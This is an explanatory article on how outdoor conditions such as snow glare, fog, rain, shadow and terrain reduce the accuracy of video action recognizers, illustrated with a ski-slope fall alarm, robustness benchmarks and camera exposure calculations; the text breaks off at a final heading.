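# How weather, snow glare and terrain degrade video action recognition outdoors

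## What an action recognizer does and what changes outdoors

Video action recognition, a branch of computer vision, identifies what a person is doing in a video. An action recognizer takes a short run of frames, called a clip, and returns a label such as "skiing" or "opening a door". Most recognizers are trained on ordinary web video. Outdoors, snow glare, fog, rain, shadow and uneven ground change what the camera records, so the recognizer makes more mistakes.

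A ski resort might want a camera above a slope to trigger an alert whenever someone falls. Nearly all the footage will show skiers turning. A skier in a hard turn leans far over, drops a hip towards the snow and throws up spray. A skier who has just lost an edge can look much the same for a few tenths of a second. Then the turning skier rises and rolls onto the other edge, while the falling skier keeps going down, slides and stops. A single frame often isn't enough to tell a turn from a fall, so the software needs to analyze movement across frames.

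PlanetSKI's *AI-Powered Video System for Skiers* (2025) describes a pilot at SNØ Oslo, Norway's only indoor ski area, where ceiling-mounted 6K cameras film several skiers at once and software makes a personal video of every run. The hall has snow and slopes but no sun, fog or trees.

### Two ways to build a recognizer

One design feeds the whole clip to a single network, and the older networks of this type are 3D convolutional networks. A convolutional network for photographs slides a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture and records how well each patch matches a pattern. The 3D version extends the filter through time, so it covers the same patch in several consecutive frames and can respond specifically to an edge that is moving left. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) trained a variant of C3D, an early 3D convolutional network,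 on clips of 16 frames, which last 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second. For a longer video, they scored each 16-frame piece separately and averaged the scores. Averaging suits a ten-second video of someone swimming but works poorly for a fall, because if the fall fills two of fifteen pieces, the other thirteen pull the average towards ordinary skiing.

Video transformers have largely replaced these networks. A transformer cuts the frames into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (a token), and computes for every token how much weight each of the others should have. A patch that shows a ski in the first frame can directly influence a patch that shows it in the last, whereas a 3D convolution has a limited reach through time, as *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) points out. Comparing all the tokens takes a lot of computation, so the models limit it by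 taking few frames. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) compares six recognizers, four convolutional and two transformers, which take between 8 and 32 frames.

A third family of whole-clip models starts from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching sentence similar lists of numbers. To classify a clip, the software turns each candidate label into a sentence and picks the label whose sentence has numbers closest to the clip's. *Multi-Scale Latent Temporal Compression Attention and Video-Text Cross Attention Fusion* (2026) lists M2-CLIP among the systems that adapt such models to video. The wording of the sentences matters. *Open-Vocabulary Temporal Action Localization using Multimodal Guidance* (2024), which is about finding named actions in long videos, prints a set of machine-written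 descriptions of "skiing" that mention snow-covered slopes, ski lifts, poles and helmets. These details help tell skiing from swimming but not a fall from a turn, since both happen among the same lifts and poles.

The other common design works in stages, with a front end that finds the person before the action is classified. A detector draws a box around each skier, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, and often a pose estimator marks the joints, which together form a skeleton. Fujita, Moro and colleagues, in *Danger Detection in Skiing using a Helmet-mounted 360-degree Camera*, built a complete system of this kind to warn a skier about others nearby. The detector YOLOv8 finds the skiers and a tracker follows them. The system then uses simple geometry to check whether anyone is within five metres or heading towards the wearer. To assess posture, the pose estimator ViTPose extracts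 the joint coordinates and a small network classifies them as "safe" or "danger". The team filmed 72 clips at an indoor slope in Japan, with experienced skiers and snowboarders who overtook or fell on instruction.

One reason to use stages is to keep detail when the subject is small in the frame. Whole-clip models usually shrink the picture, and Schiappa and colleagues used 224 by 224 pixels throughout. If a skier stands 200 pixels tall in a frame 3,200 pixels high, shrinking the frame to 224 leaves the skier 14 pixels tall, too small to tell a bent knee from a buckled one. A front end can crop the skier out at full resolution first.

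Snow can also make people harder to detect. In *Ski Fall Detection from Digital Images Using Deep Learning*, Zhu and Yan (2022) tried to detect fallen skiers in frames from YouTube and their own videos, and noted that clothing blends easily into the slope. They trained the same kind of detector on three versions of the frames. It reached a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.76 on the original frames, 0.85 on skeletons drawn on black, and 0.94 on the original frames with coloured skeletons drawn over them. It is believable that the skeletons helped, but the size of the improvement is unreliable. Each version had only 282 images, and Zhu and Yan split the YouTube material by frame, so near-identical frames may have ended up in both training and validation. The detector also judged still frames, so this is strictly object detection, not action recognition.

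Despite these advantages, staged systems depend on their front end. If it misses 30 of 100 falling skiers, no later classifier can recover them. Falls are also the hardest case for the front end, because the body folds up or turns upside down. To address this problem, *Improved 2D Keypoint Detection in Out-of-Balance and Fall Situations* (2021) assembled 533 images of alpine skiing for injury analysis and proposed rotating the input image and applying a simple model of how a body can move.

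Skeleton models and whole-video models are both still in use. Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) benchmarked both, along with mixtures of the two, on *SAFER-Activities*, a collection of over 66 hours of video for detecting falls in health care.

### What the training videos contain

Four collections dominate the research.

| Collection | Classes | Clips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | 13,320 | YouTube |
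| HMDB51 | 51 | 6,766 | Films, YouTube, other web video |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | YouTube |
| Something-Something V2 | 174 | 220,847 | Volunteers' own recordings, made for pay |

The UCF101 dataset has a single class for skiing. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), who introduced the dataset, sorted the clips of each class into 25 groups, and clips within a group may share a background or an actor. UCF101 is therefore less varied than its size suggests. Kay and colleagues count only about 2,500 source videos behind its 13,320 clips.

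Each Kinetics clip comes from a different video. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) describes a later edition with 700 classes and around 650,000 clips. The 400-class version has 18 classes under "snow + ice", including snowboarding, ski jumping and three kinds of skiing, but none for a skier falling. The closest class is "faceplanting", with 441 clips, which Kay and colleagues grouped under movement on land. A resort that wants a fall alarm has to collect its own clips of falls and train the recognizer further on them.

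The way Kay and colleagues chose the clips probably favours footage in which the action is easy to see. They searched YouTube by title, ran image classifiers over the frames to find likely moments, cut about ten seconds around each, and asked paid workers whether they could see a person performing the action. They kept a clip only if at least three people said yes. They note that the clips have plenty of camera shake, shadow and uneven light, but a clip in which fog or glare hides the skier would tend to fail the workers' check.

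In Something-Something V2, the captions came before the videos. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) describe the first version in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They gave crowd workers caption templates, such as "Putting something behind something", and the workers filmed themselves acting these out with objects of their choice. The researchers worried that networks would "cheat" by identifying the action from a single frame, so they grouped near-identical actions together, such as poking an object so that it falls over, poking it so that it barely moves, and pretending to poke it. The background gives almost no clue to the action.

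Meier, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *TrAction*, gave a classifier built on DINOv2, a network for still images, only the centre frame of each video. It named the right class for 66.5% of Kinetics-400 videos but 30.8% of Something-Something V2 videos. They also trained a model only on the paths of up to 2,500 points followed through the video, with no images, and it reached 33.1% on Kinetics and 45.2% on Something-Something. Schiappa and colleagues also found that shuffling, reversing or freezing frames did clear harm on Something-Something but little on the other three collections. Some Kinetics classes also depend on frame order. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses 32 that earlier researchers picked by comparing how well people recognized them with the frames in order and shuffled.

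Ski footage resembles Kinetics, but the task of identifying which way the movement went next resembles Something-Something. A recognizer can score well on Kinetics by relying on cues that help little on a ski slope.

### What "distribution shift" means

An action recognizer is trained on pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a recorded clip and *y* is its correct action label. Distribution shift means that the pairs that arise in use come from a different probability distribution than the one that produced the training pairs.

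Weather causes a shift of a particular form. The distribution of recordings, P(*x*), changes: washed-out grey skiers, rare in the training videos, become the normal case on a foggy morning. The correct label for a given scene stays the same, because a fall in fog is still a fall. It helps to keep the scene apart from the recording. If *s* is what happens on the slope and *w* is the weather and light, then

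*x* = g(*s*, *w*) and *y* = h(*s*).

Weather changes the recording but not the correct label. Textbooks often say that the distribution of recordings, P(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given the recording, P(*y* | *x*), does not. This is a fair approximation in mild fog. It fails in thick fog, where a fall and a turn can both produce the same grey rectangle and even a perfect recognizer can only guess.

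Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recognizer relies on one feature, the average change in brightness between consecutive frames inside the box around the skier. In clear training video, a turn gives 20 grey levels and a fall gives 60, because limbs, skis and snow fly in all directions. Training sets the threshold halfway, so anything above 40 counts as a fall. If fog then halves the contrast, the turn gives 10 and the fall gives 30, and the recognizer labels both as turns. The fall still gives three times the value of the turn, so a threshold of 20 would separate them, but the learned threshold misses the fall once contrast drops below two thirds of its level in the training video.

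If the fog leaves only a twentieth of the contrast, the turn scores 1 and the fall scores 3. Sensor noise of two or three grey levels is at least as large as that difference, so moving the threshold no longer helps. Falling snow can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If flakes crossing the box add 25 grey levels of change, an ordinary turn scores 45 and sets off the alarm. Real networks contain a great many learned thresholds, and degraded video can make many of them unreliable at once.

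Two other shifts are easy to confuse with this one. One is a change in the mix of actions, which Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023) call an output shift in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*. The frequency of each action, P(*y*), changes, but each action looks the same. Suppose the fall alarm catches 95% of falls and wrongly flags 2% of turns. On a slope where one event in ten is a fall, about 84% of its alarms are real. On an expert run where one event in a hundred is a fall, only about 32% are real, even though the recognizer and the picture quality are the same.

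The link between background and action can also break. Sarkar and colleagues call this context shift and give the example of mime, where the movement is present but the usual setting is missing. Suppose most of the skiing falls in the training data came from races, with orange safety netting behind them. A recognizer with scene bias, meaning that it relies on the background to name the action, may then miss a fall on an open piste in perfect visibility. In practice the shifts occur together. Flat light may well cause more falls as well as worse pictures, so a drop in accuracy on a grey day isn't enough to identify the cause.

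Weather, light and terrain degrade the video independently of the model that processes it, unlike an adversarial attack, which adds a disturbance computed to fool a model.

### Three routes from the slope to the error

Sunlit snow can be brighter than the highest value the camera can store. Snow and a pale jacket then both appear as the same white, an effect known as clipping. Shadows also cause trouble because a skier's shadow moves with the skier and has roughly the same shape. Liu and Ju (2025), in *Enhanced YOLOv11 for Robust Real-Time Skiing Action Recognition*, write that reflection from powder snow may interfere with the image.

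Fog, snow and rain come between the camera and the person. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole body, more so the farther away the person is. Snowflakes and raindrops near the lens block parts of the picture and move across it quickly, which adds motion unrelated to the action.

Terrain changes how a skier appears to the camera, and sometimes how the skier moves. A slope tilts the body relative to the camera, a ridge or mogul can hide the legs, and trees and other skiers can hide the rest. Liu and Ju remark that skiers make larger movements in powder and more compact ones on hard snow, so the same turn can look different on another day even with no loss of image quality. In a system that works in stages, occlusion causes errors early. Zhu and Yan found that their detector missed some skiers whose skeletons the pose estimator had already drawn, and they suspected distance, small size, crowding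 and occlusion.

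## How robustness to outdoor conditions is measured

Most robustness tests reuse an existing test set. Researchers use software to add fog, rain or blur to its videos, then compare a recognizer's accuracy on the altered copies with its accuracy on the originals, called clean accuracy. The copies keep the original labels, so nobody has to label the videos again. These added degradations are called synthetic corruptions, and most benchmarks apply each one at five levels of severity.

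### Mean performance and retained accuracy

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, reduced these comparisons to a few numbers. Let *A*(*c*, *s*) be the accuracy on videos with corruption *c* at severity *s*. Performance under one corruption, PC, is the average over its five severities:

PC(*c*) = [*A*(*c*, 1) + *A*(*c*, 2) + … + *A*(*c*, 5)] / 5

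Mean performance under corruption, mPC, is the average of PC over all the corruptions in the benchmark, here twelve:

mPC = [PC(*c*₁) + PC(*c*₂) + … + PC(*c*₁₂)] / 12

Retained accuracy, rPC, is that mean as a share of clean accuracy:

rPC = mPC / *A*(clean)

TimeSformer, a video transformer, correctly labels 82.2% of the clean videos in the Mini Kinetics test set. Its twelve PC scores range from 55.3% in fog to 81.1% when the frame rate changes. Their mean, mPC, is 857.2 / 12 = 71.4%. Retained accuracy is 71.4 / 82.2 = 86.9%, so for every 100 clean videos TimeSformer labels correctly, it labels about 87 correctly, on average, when the videos are corrupted.

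Schiappa and colleagues report the loss in two ways. Their relative robustness is again retained accuracy, calculated for each corruption and severity and then averaged. Their absolute robustness is 1 minus the accuracy loss, with the loss in percentage points divided by 100. The two scores can differ widely. On Something-Something V2 with random pixel noise, the convolutional network SlowFast scores 0.45 on the absolute measure and 0.12 on the relative one, which implies that its accuracy fell from about 62% to between 7% and 8%. The relative score is the better guide here, because an absolute score of 0.45 could suggest that the model kept almost half its accuracy.

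Retained accuracy can mislead too, because a model that does poorly on clean video can keep all of its accuracy under corruption. Yi and colleagues also trained a small network on foggy video alone, which then got 41.6% on clean video and 41.8% on average under corruption, so its retained accuracy is 100.5%. The same network trained on clean video did better on both, with 78.9% and 65.8%. The number of possible answers matters as well. An alarm that only chooses between "fall" and "turn" gets half of a balanced test right by guessing. If its accuracy drops from 95% in clear weather to 50% in fog, its retained accuracy is still 53%, although it now does no better than guessing.

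A third measure, mean corruption error, divides a model's error rate on each corruption by that of a fixed reference model, averages these ratios and multiplies by 100. Singh and Chhipa (2026) used it to test MATA, an add-on that adapts CLIP to tell similar actions apart from a few examples. On competition dives, MATA scores 44.3 against 100 for the reference, so its error rate on corrupted video averages less than half the reference's. But on clean video its error rate is already 37% of the reference's (19.9% against 54.2%), so most of its good corruption score comes from being a better recognizer to begin with. The two are much closer in retained accuracy, at 91% for MATA and 85% for the reference. The test covers noise, blur, dropped frames, JPEG compression and brightness, but not weather.

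Averaging over severities also hides how quickly scores fall as conditions worsen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recognizer scores 80, 76, 68, 50 and 26% as fog thickens from level 1 to level 5, and another scores 62, 61, 60, 59 and 58%. Both have a PC of 60%, but the first is far better on a slope with thin morning mist and the second is far better on a slope that is often inside a cloud. Because the levels are software settings, a resort can't use even all five scores to predict how its camera will do at 50 metres of visibility.

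### The benchmark of 2021

Yi and colleagues built two benchmarks, Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, by applying twelve corruptions at five severities to validation videos from 200 classes of Kinetics and 87 classes of Something-Something V2. Seven corruptions arise when a camera records the scene: shot noise (the graininess of low light), motion blur, fog, rain, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour saturation. The other five come from compressing and transmitting the video. They evaluated more than 60 models, all trained on clean video so that the corruptions would be new to them.

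The models are old, but few later studies of action recognition report fog, rain, contrast and brightness separately for so many networks. The table shows four of the eight main networks. 3D ResNet-50 and X3D-M are both 3D convolutional networks, but X3D-M is much lighter. TAM works mainly on single frames.

| Model | Test set | Clean | Fog | Rain | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
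| TimeSformer | Mini Kinetics-C | 82.2 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 62.7 | 76.1 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Mini Kinetics-C | 73.0 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| X3D-M | Mini Kinetics-C | 62.6 | 36.9 | 44.4 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| TAM | Mini Kinetics-C | 66.9 | 35.8 | 47.8 | 38.2 | 58.0 |
| TimeSformer | Mini SSV2-C | 60.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 54.3 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Mini SSV2-C | 57.4 | 39.7 | 24.4 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| X3D-M | Mini SSV2-C | 49.9 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
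| TAM | Mini SSV2-C | 61.8 | 43.3 | 19.2 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities.*

Of the four corruptions, brightness does the least harm in every case. On Mini Kinetics-C, fog and low contrast both badly affect the convolutional networks, which makes sense because fog lowers contrast. On Mini SSV2-C, rain is often the worst. The accuracy of 3D ResNet-50 drops from 57.4% to 24.4% in rain, but only to 39.7% in fog. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain damages movement information more than low contrast does. A ski-fall alarm also depends on movement, so the Mini SSV2-C results are probably more relevant to it.

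Yi and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more robust than the convolutional networks, and on average it is. On Mini Kinetics-C, TimeSformer retains 86.9% of its clean accuracy and 3D ResNet-50 retains 81.1%. But both models retain 67.3% in fog, calculated by dividing each fog score by the clean score. On Mini SSV2-C, TimeSformer retains 68% in fog, a smaller share than six of the seven convolutional networks retain. Its average lead comes from other corruptions, especially rain and shot noise. Someone choosing a recognizer for a foggy site would benefit from TimeSformer's higher clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics, but couldn't expect it to lose a smaller share of that accuracy in fog.

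### Ninety perturbations and a set of real clips

Schiappa and colleagues ran a larger test with fewer models. They used 18 kinds of perturbation at five severities each, for a total of 90, compared with 60 for Yi and colleagues. The 18 kinds cover noise, blur, compression, camera movement and changes to the order or timing of frames. None simulates weather or changes brightness or contrast. The benchmark of Yi and colleagues includes fog and rain but not snow, so neither set of synthetic corruptions directly measures the effect of snowfall.

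Some results are still relevant to outdoor cameras. Tilting every frame by the same angle roughly simulates a badly levelled camera. With this tilt, the convolutional network R3D retains 67% of its Kinetics accuracy and the transformer MViT retains 87%. With motion blur, they retain 63% and 82%. Across all the perturbations on Kinetics, the two transformers retain 88% and 91%, and the four convolutional networks retain between 78% and 80%.

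Part of that gap comes from pretraining, which means training on a large dataset before the target one. Schiappa and colleagues trained some models on UCF101 from scratch and others after pretraining on Kinetics. When camera movement was added, MViT retained 89% with pretraining and 55% without it, while R3D retained 74% from scratch. A resort with few clips of its own should start from a pretrained network, particularly if it wants to use a transformer.

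Yi and colleagues found that networks that were larger and needed more computation were more robust. But in the test by Schiappa and colleagues, X3D, with 3.8 million parameters, retained as much accuracy on Kinetics as convolutional networks with eight or nine times as many. The studies used different corruptions and training, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Schiappa and colleagues also collected real footage by searching YouTube for the names of 47 UCF101 action classes together with words such as "fog", "at night" or "obstructed view". They checked the results by hand and cut them into clips of under ten seconds. The resulting dataset, UCF101-DS, has 4,708 clips of natural shifts, which are changes present in the scene during filming. Lighting accounts for 616 clips, outdoor scenery for 777 and occlusion for 59. The lighting clips show darkness and night,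 and there is no category for glare.

UCF101-DS includes 287 weather clips, about 6% of its 4,708 clips, found with search words for fog, rain, mud and snow. The full set comes from only 536 videos, so if the weather clips follow the same ratio, they come from about 33 videos, spread over several kinds of weather and many actions. That is enough videos to show that a recognizer can fail in real weather, but too few to measure how much worse snow is than rain.

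On this footage, MViT was generally more robust than the convolutional network ResNet50, particularly to occlusion and changes of scene. ResNet50 did better with unusual playback speeds and with the age of the people shown. Overall, Schiappa and colleagues conclude that the models "are not typically robust to natural distribution shifts".

### Benchmarks that include snow

Kinetics50-C tests action recognition on video with synthetic snow and other corruptions. It has 2,466 test videos with sound, drawn from 50 Kinetics classes. *Analytic Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Multi-Modality Corruption* (2024) lists 15 visual corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast, each at five severities. *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the same list and adds six kinds of noise to the sound, such as wind and thunder. Researchers mostly use Kinetics50-C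 to study test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model adjusts itself to the unlabelled video it receives.

Maharana, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting*, use it to study a recognizer that has to keep adjusting as one corruption follows another. The recognizer uses both sound and picture. Adding snow to the picture doesn't change the sound, so a score from such a test probably overstates how well recognition would work with a camera that has no microphone.

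Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, tested synthetic fog and snow on a different task, finding the right caption for a video. At the highest severity, the model CLIP4Clip ranked the right caption first for 26.7% of foggy videos and 14.9% of snowy ones. Each team's software determines what "snow at severity 5" means, so this result doesn't show that snow is harder than fog in general, and two benchmarks may contain different amounts of snow at the same severity level.

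Larger tests of snow have appeared in video question answering, where a model answers questions about a video. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduces PVRBench, which has more than 9,000 videos and about 51,000 questions. Its twelve disturbances include fog, rain, snow, overexposure, shadow, camera shake and objects that block the view. The videos come from real and simulated drone flights over cities and from scans of indoor rooms. A typical question is which way the drone should go next or how far away an object is. The benchmark doesn't test action labelling, so its scores show how general video models perform on degraded video and can't be used to estimate how well a fall alarm would work.

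Google's Gemini-3-Pro fell from 0.62 on clean video to an average of 0.55 under the disturbances, retaining 89% of its score. The open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 0.51 to 0.33, retaining 65%. Both models did worse when something blocked the view than in bad weather. Gemini scored 0.52 with a blocked view and 0.55 in weather, and Qwen scored 0.28 and 0.34. The weather score combines fog, rain and snow, and the lighting score combines overexposure with dusk, night and shadow, so neither shows the effect of snow or glare alone.

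*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 more recent open models on twelve synthetic corruptions. It applied rain, snow, fog and night to driving videos, and overexposure and seven other corruptions to videos of daily life. Every model was 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points less accurate than on clean video. The two strongest, both versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, lost the least, at nearly eight points. Overexposure was one of the milder corruptions. Qwen3.6, the newer of the two, scored 85.4% on overexposed videos and 80.3% across all corruptions.

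### Why added weather need not predict real weather

GRAPE-Bench also has a real half, with 572 driving clips recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beats Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in all four synthetic driving conditions but loses to it in all four real ones, so choosing between them by synthetic scores would have meant choosing the worse model for real conditions.

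The reversal is good evidence against trusting synthetic rankings, with two reservations. First, averaged over the three levels of question, MiniCPM's lead on the synthetic clips is about 3.5 points in rain and 3.7 in snow but only half a point in fog, which could easily be chance. Second, the synthetic driving clips come from one collection and the real ones from six others, and people contributed more to writing the questions for the real clips, so Cosmos-Reason2 might suit that footage or those questions better.

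Older studies of photographs also disagree about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real conditions. Yi and colleagues cite work by Taori and others, who found that it didn't imply robustness to natural shifts, and a reply by Hendrycks and others, who found that methods which help with synthetic corruptions also help with real blurry photographs. In GRAPE-Bench, fine-tuning a model on the synthetic videos raised its accuracy on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%, which supports some carry-over. Tests with added weather seem to give a rough idea of how a model performs in real weather, but they seem a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores.

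Movement is one of several reasons to expect a mismatch between simulated and real weather. Real snowflakes fall, drift and pass the lens at different speeds, and software has to imitate all of this from frame to frame. Yi and colleagues count rain among the corruptions that depend only on the content of a single frame. If the streaks jump about at random between frames, they add flicker that real rain doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues applied the same pattern to every frame of a video, which suits steady fog but would leave snow hanging still in the air. Flicker and a frozen pattern are quite different disturbances for a recognizer that relies on changes between frames.

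Distance also makes fog hard to simulate. Real fog hides a far skier more than a near one, but an ordinary video file contains no distances, so software has to estimate them or spread the fog evenly. PVRBench takes the depth of the scene into account, but its published formula multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, which can only darken a picture. Fog, snow and overexposure make pictures brighter, so PVRBench must use some further step to produce them.

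Real weather also affects how the camera records the video. A white slope or a dark sky changes the exposure, falling snow can pull the focus away from the skier, and the camera then compresses the footage with the snowflakes in it. Synthetic corruption is instead added to video that a camera has already exposed, focused and compressed in good conditions.

People also behave differently in bad weather, and filters that simulate the weather don't reproduce this. In a snowstorm, skiers put up their hoods, slow down and stay close together, and fewer of them are on the slope.

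Real weather can be easier for a recognizer than synthetic weather. Snow in a real clip is a useful hint that the action is skiing, and a recognizer with scene bias will use it. Synthetic snow added to a video of someone swimming misleads it. A benchmark that adds snow to every class will therefore overstate the harm for winter sports when the task is to name the sport. It won't overstate the harm when the task is to tell a fall from a turn, because snow doesn't help distinguish them.

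Calculating retained accuracy requires a clean score for the same actions, which real footage found on the web rarely provides. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 84.7% of the questions about real rain correctly and 79.8% of those about real snow. This difference can't be attributed to the weather alone, because the clips and questions also differ, and the snow questions may have been harder.

### What an average leaves out

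Suppose a site has fog 10% of the time, and that TimeSformer's scores on Mini Kinetics-C apply there. Its accuracy over the whole season would be

0.9 × 82.2 + 0.1 × 55.3 = 79.5%.

On foggy days the share of wrong labels rises from 17.8% to 44.7%. A manager who saw only the 79.5% accuracy, which is less than three points below the clear-weather figure, would have no reason to worry. If poor visibility also causes falls, the recognizer is least accurate when falls are more likely.

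The equal weights in a benchmark average are arbitrary. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) gives fog one twelfth of the weight, the same as a transmission error. On Mini SSV2-C, TAM has a higher mPC than X3D-M, 45.7% to 40.7%, but in rain TAM gets 19.2% and X3D-M gets 37.0%. Someone who used mPC to choose between them for a rainy site would pick TAM and get about half of X3D-M's accuracy in rain.

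Averages also give all mistakes equal weight. GRAPE-Bench asks questions at three levels about each video, from basic ones, such as whether the car stopped for a red light, to hard ones, such as how many vehicles were queuing on the left at the start. In synthetic fog, Qwen3.6 beats InternVL3.5 38B by about five points over the three levels but does slightly worse on the basic questions, 80.8% against 82.3%. The model that rated the questions for safety rated the basic ones highest on average. A skiing recognizer whose classes include carved turns, skidded turns and falls has the same problem, because confusing the two kinds of turn lowers accuracy as much as missing a fall.

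Accuracy can be useless when events are rare. If one event in a hundred is a fall, a program that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate in both fog and sunshine. The two figures to report for a fall alarm are the share of falls it catches and the number of false alarms per hour of video, each broken down by condition.

### What a sound outdoor test needs

Test clips should come from places and days not used in training. Clips from one afternoon share the light, the state of the snow and many of the same jackets. If these clips are split between training and testing, the recognizer can score well by relying on those details instead of the action. Splitting by frame, as Zhu and Yan did, is even worse. A resort with cameras on five slopes could train on three and test on the other two, using different weeks for training and testing.

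Tests should also measure performance in familiar and unfamiliar weather separately, because a single score on mixed weather measures neither. A resort that has foggy footage to train on needs to know how well the recognizer works on other foggy days, and how well it works in conditions missing from training, such as the first heavy snowfall after the cameras go up. To measure the second, testers must leave one kind of weather out of training completely, as Yi and colleagues did with every corruption in their main test.

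Ideally, each bad-weather clip would be matched with a clean clip of the same action filmed at the same time, a method called paired capture. This is fairly easy for overexposure, since two cameras side by side can use different exposure settings. Fog can't be tested this way, because a slope can't be foggy and clear at the same moment. The next best option is to have the same skiers stage the same falls in front of the same camera on a clear day and a foggy one. Staged falls may look different from real ones, but the comparison between the two days would be fair.

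A robustness score has to cover the whole system, including the detector that finds people for the classifier. Suppose 100 skiers fall in fog, the detector finds 60 of them, and the classifier recognizes 54 of those as falls. The classifier recognizes 90% of the falls it receives, but the resort's alarm catches only 54% of all the falls. A test that starts from clips already cropped around skiers would report 90%, and the gap between the two figures is likely to be large in fog.

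Finally, a test needs enough falls in each condition. If an alarm catches 24 of 30 falls in fog, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Narrowing that to five points either way would take around 250 falls in fog, which a single resort is unlikely to record in a winter. Cutting long videos into many clips doesn't solve the problem. One video in UCF101-DS supplies 76 clips of the same haircut, of which MViT labelled 32 correctly and ResNet50 labelled 18. Because the clips all show one haircut, they are weak evidence of how well either model recognizes haircuts in general.

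## How snow glare, sun and shadow alter the recorded image

On a sunny slope, most of the light reaching a camera comes from the snow. Fresh snow reflects 85 to 90% of visible light, while bare ground reflects 10 to 20% and green forest 3 to 10%, according to Knapp (2018) of the Weather Data Library at Kansas State University. NASA Earthdata also lists fresh snow at up to 90%. Automatic exposure that works well on a playing field therefore tends to make skiers too dark.

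### From sunlight to the network's input

Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing the Unseen*, describe how a camera turns light into a pixel value:

*I* = f(Δ*t* · *V* · *E*)

*E* is the light from one point in the scene, *V* is the share of that light the lens passes at that place in the frame (usually less towards the corners), and Δ*t* is the exposure time. The camera response function f turns the collected light into a number.

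Most cameras set the exposure automatically, averaging the brightness of the frame and lengthening or shortening the exposure until the average reaches a target. A traditional target is the brightness of a card that reflects 18% of the light, which looks mid-grey. This suits a scene with a mixture of light and dark surfaces, but if snow fills the frame, it turns the snow grey and darkens everything else by the same factor.

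Take snow that reflects 85% of the light and assume that a dark jacket reflects 5%. To record the snow as 18% grey, the camera scales all the light by 0.18 / 0.85, or about 0.21. The jacket, which should record as 0.05 of full white, records as 0.0106. Ordinary video then stores each value as one of 256 levels, along a curve that reserves more levels for dark tones. With the standard sRGB curve, a value *L* becomes

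level = 255 × (1.055 × *L*^(1/2.4) − 0.055).

The jacket is recorded at level 26. If the exposure had been set so that a perfectly white surface just reached 255, the jacket would be at 63 and the snow at 237. These levels are only a guide, because cameras differ in their exposure targets and tone curves. If a camera exposed the snow at half of full white, the jacket would be at 48.

The lower level also flattens the detail inside the jacket. If its folds reflect between 4% and 6% of the light, they span 13 levels at the matched exposure and 7 at the snow-driven exposure. The sensor also collects about a fifth as much light from the jacket there, which makes the random grain about 2.2 times as strong relative to the signal.

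In the last step before recognition, software normalises the input by dividing the pixel levels by 255, subtracting a fixed number (often 0.45) and dividing by another (often 0.225). The jacket enters the network as −0.90 at the matched exposure and −1.55 at the snow-driven one. Because the constants are the same for every clip, normalisation does not correct the exposure error.

### What shade adds

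A stop is a doubling or halving of light. In full sun, the snow in the example is 17 times as bright as the jacket, a range of about four stops. If a row of trees cuts the sunlight on the skier to an eighth, the sunlit snow is 136 times as bright as the shaded jacket, a range of about seven stops. The table shows the levels at three exposures.

| Surface | Snow metered as 18% grey | Matched to reflectance | Jacket metered as 18% grey |
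|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit snow | 118 | 237 | 255 (clipped) |
| Sunlit jacket | 26 | 63 | 118 |
| Shaded snow | 41 | 92 | 166 |
| Shaded jacket | 4 | 18 | 41 |

*Calculated levels out of 255, for shade that receives one eighth of the sunlight.*

When the camera exposes for the sunlit jacket, the snow clips because it is about three times too bright to record. Any sunlit surface that reflects more than 28% of the light then turns the same white as the snow, including pale trousers and most light-coloured helmets. When the camera exposes for the snow, the folds of the shaded jacket occupy only levels 3 to 5.

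Other outdoor scenes cause the same conflict. *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) reports that ordinary automatic exposure left images from a moving vehicle too dark because the sky was bright. In *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), a paper on measuring a driver's heart rate by camera, a sun visor shaded the forehead while sunset glare lit the lower face. Automatic exposure and a long fixed exposure both saturated most of the face, and a short exposure left the forehead too dark to use.

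The brightness range on a real slope can be wider than in the example, because sun glints off ice and trees may stand in deep shade. Gamache and colleagues filmed a Québec forest in winter with a 12-bit camera, which records 4,096 levels instead of 256. Single frames still had saturated pixels at both the bright and dark ends. To cover the whole range, the team cycled through six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds.

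### Four kinds of damage

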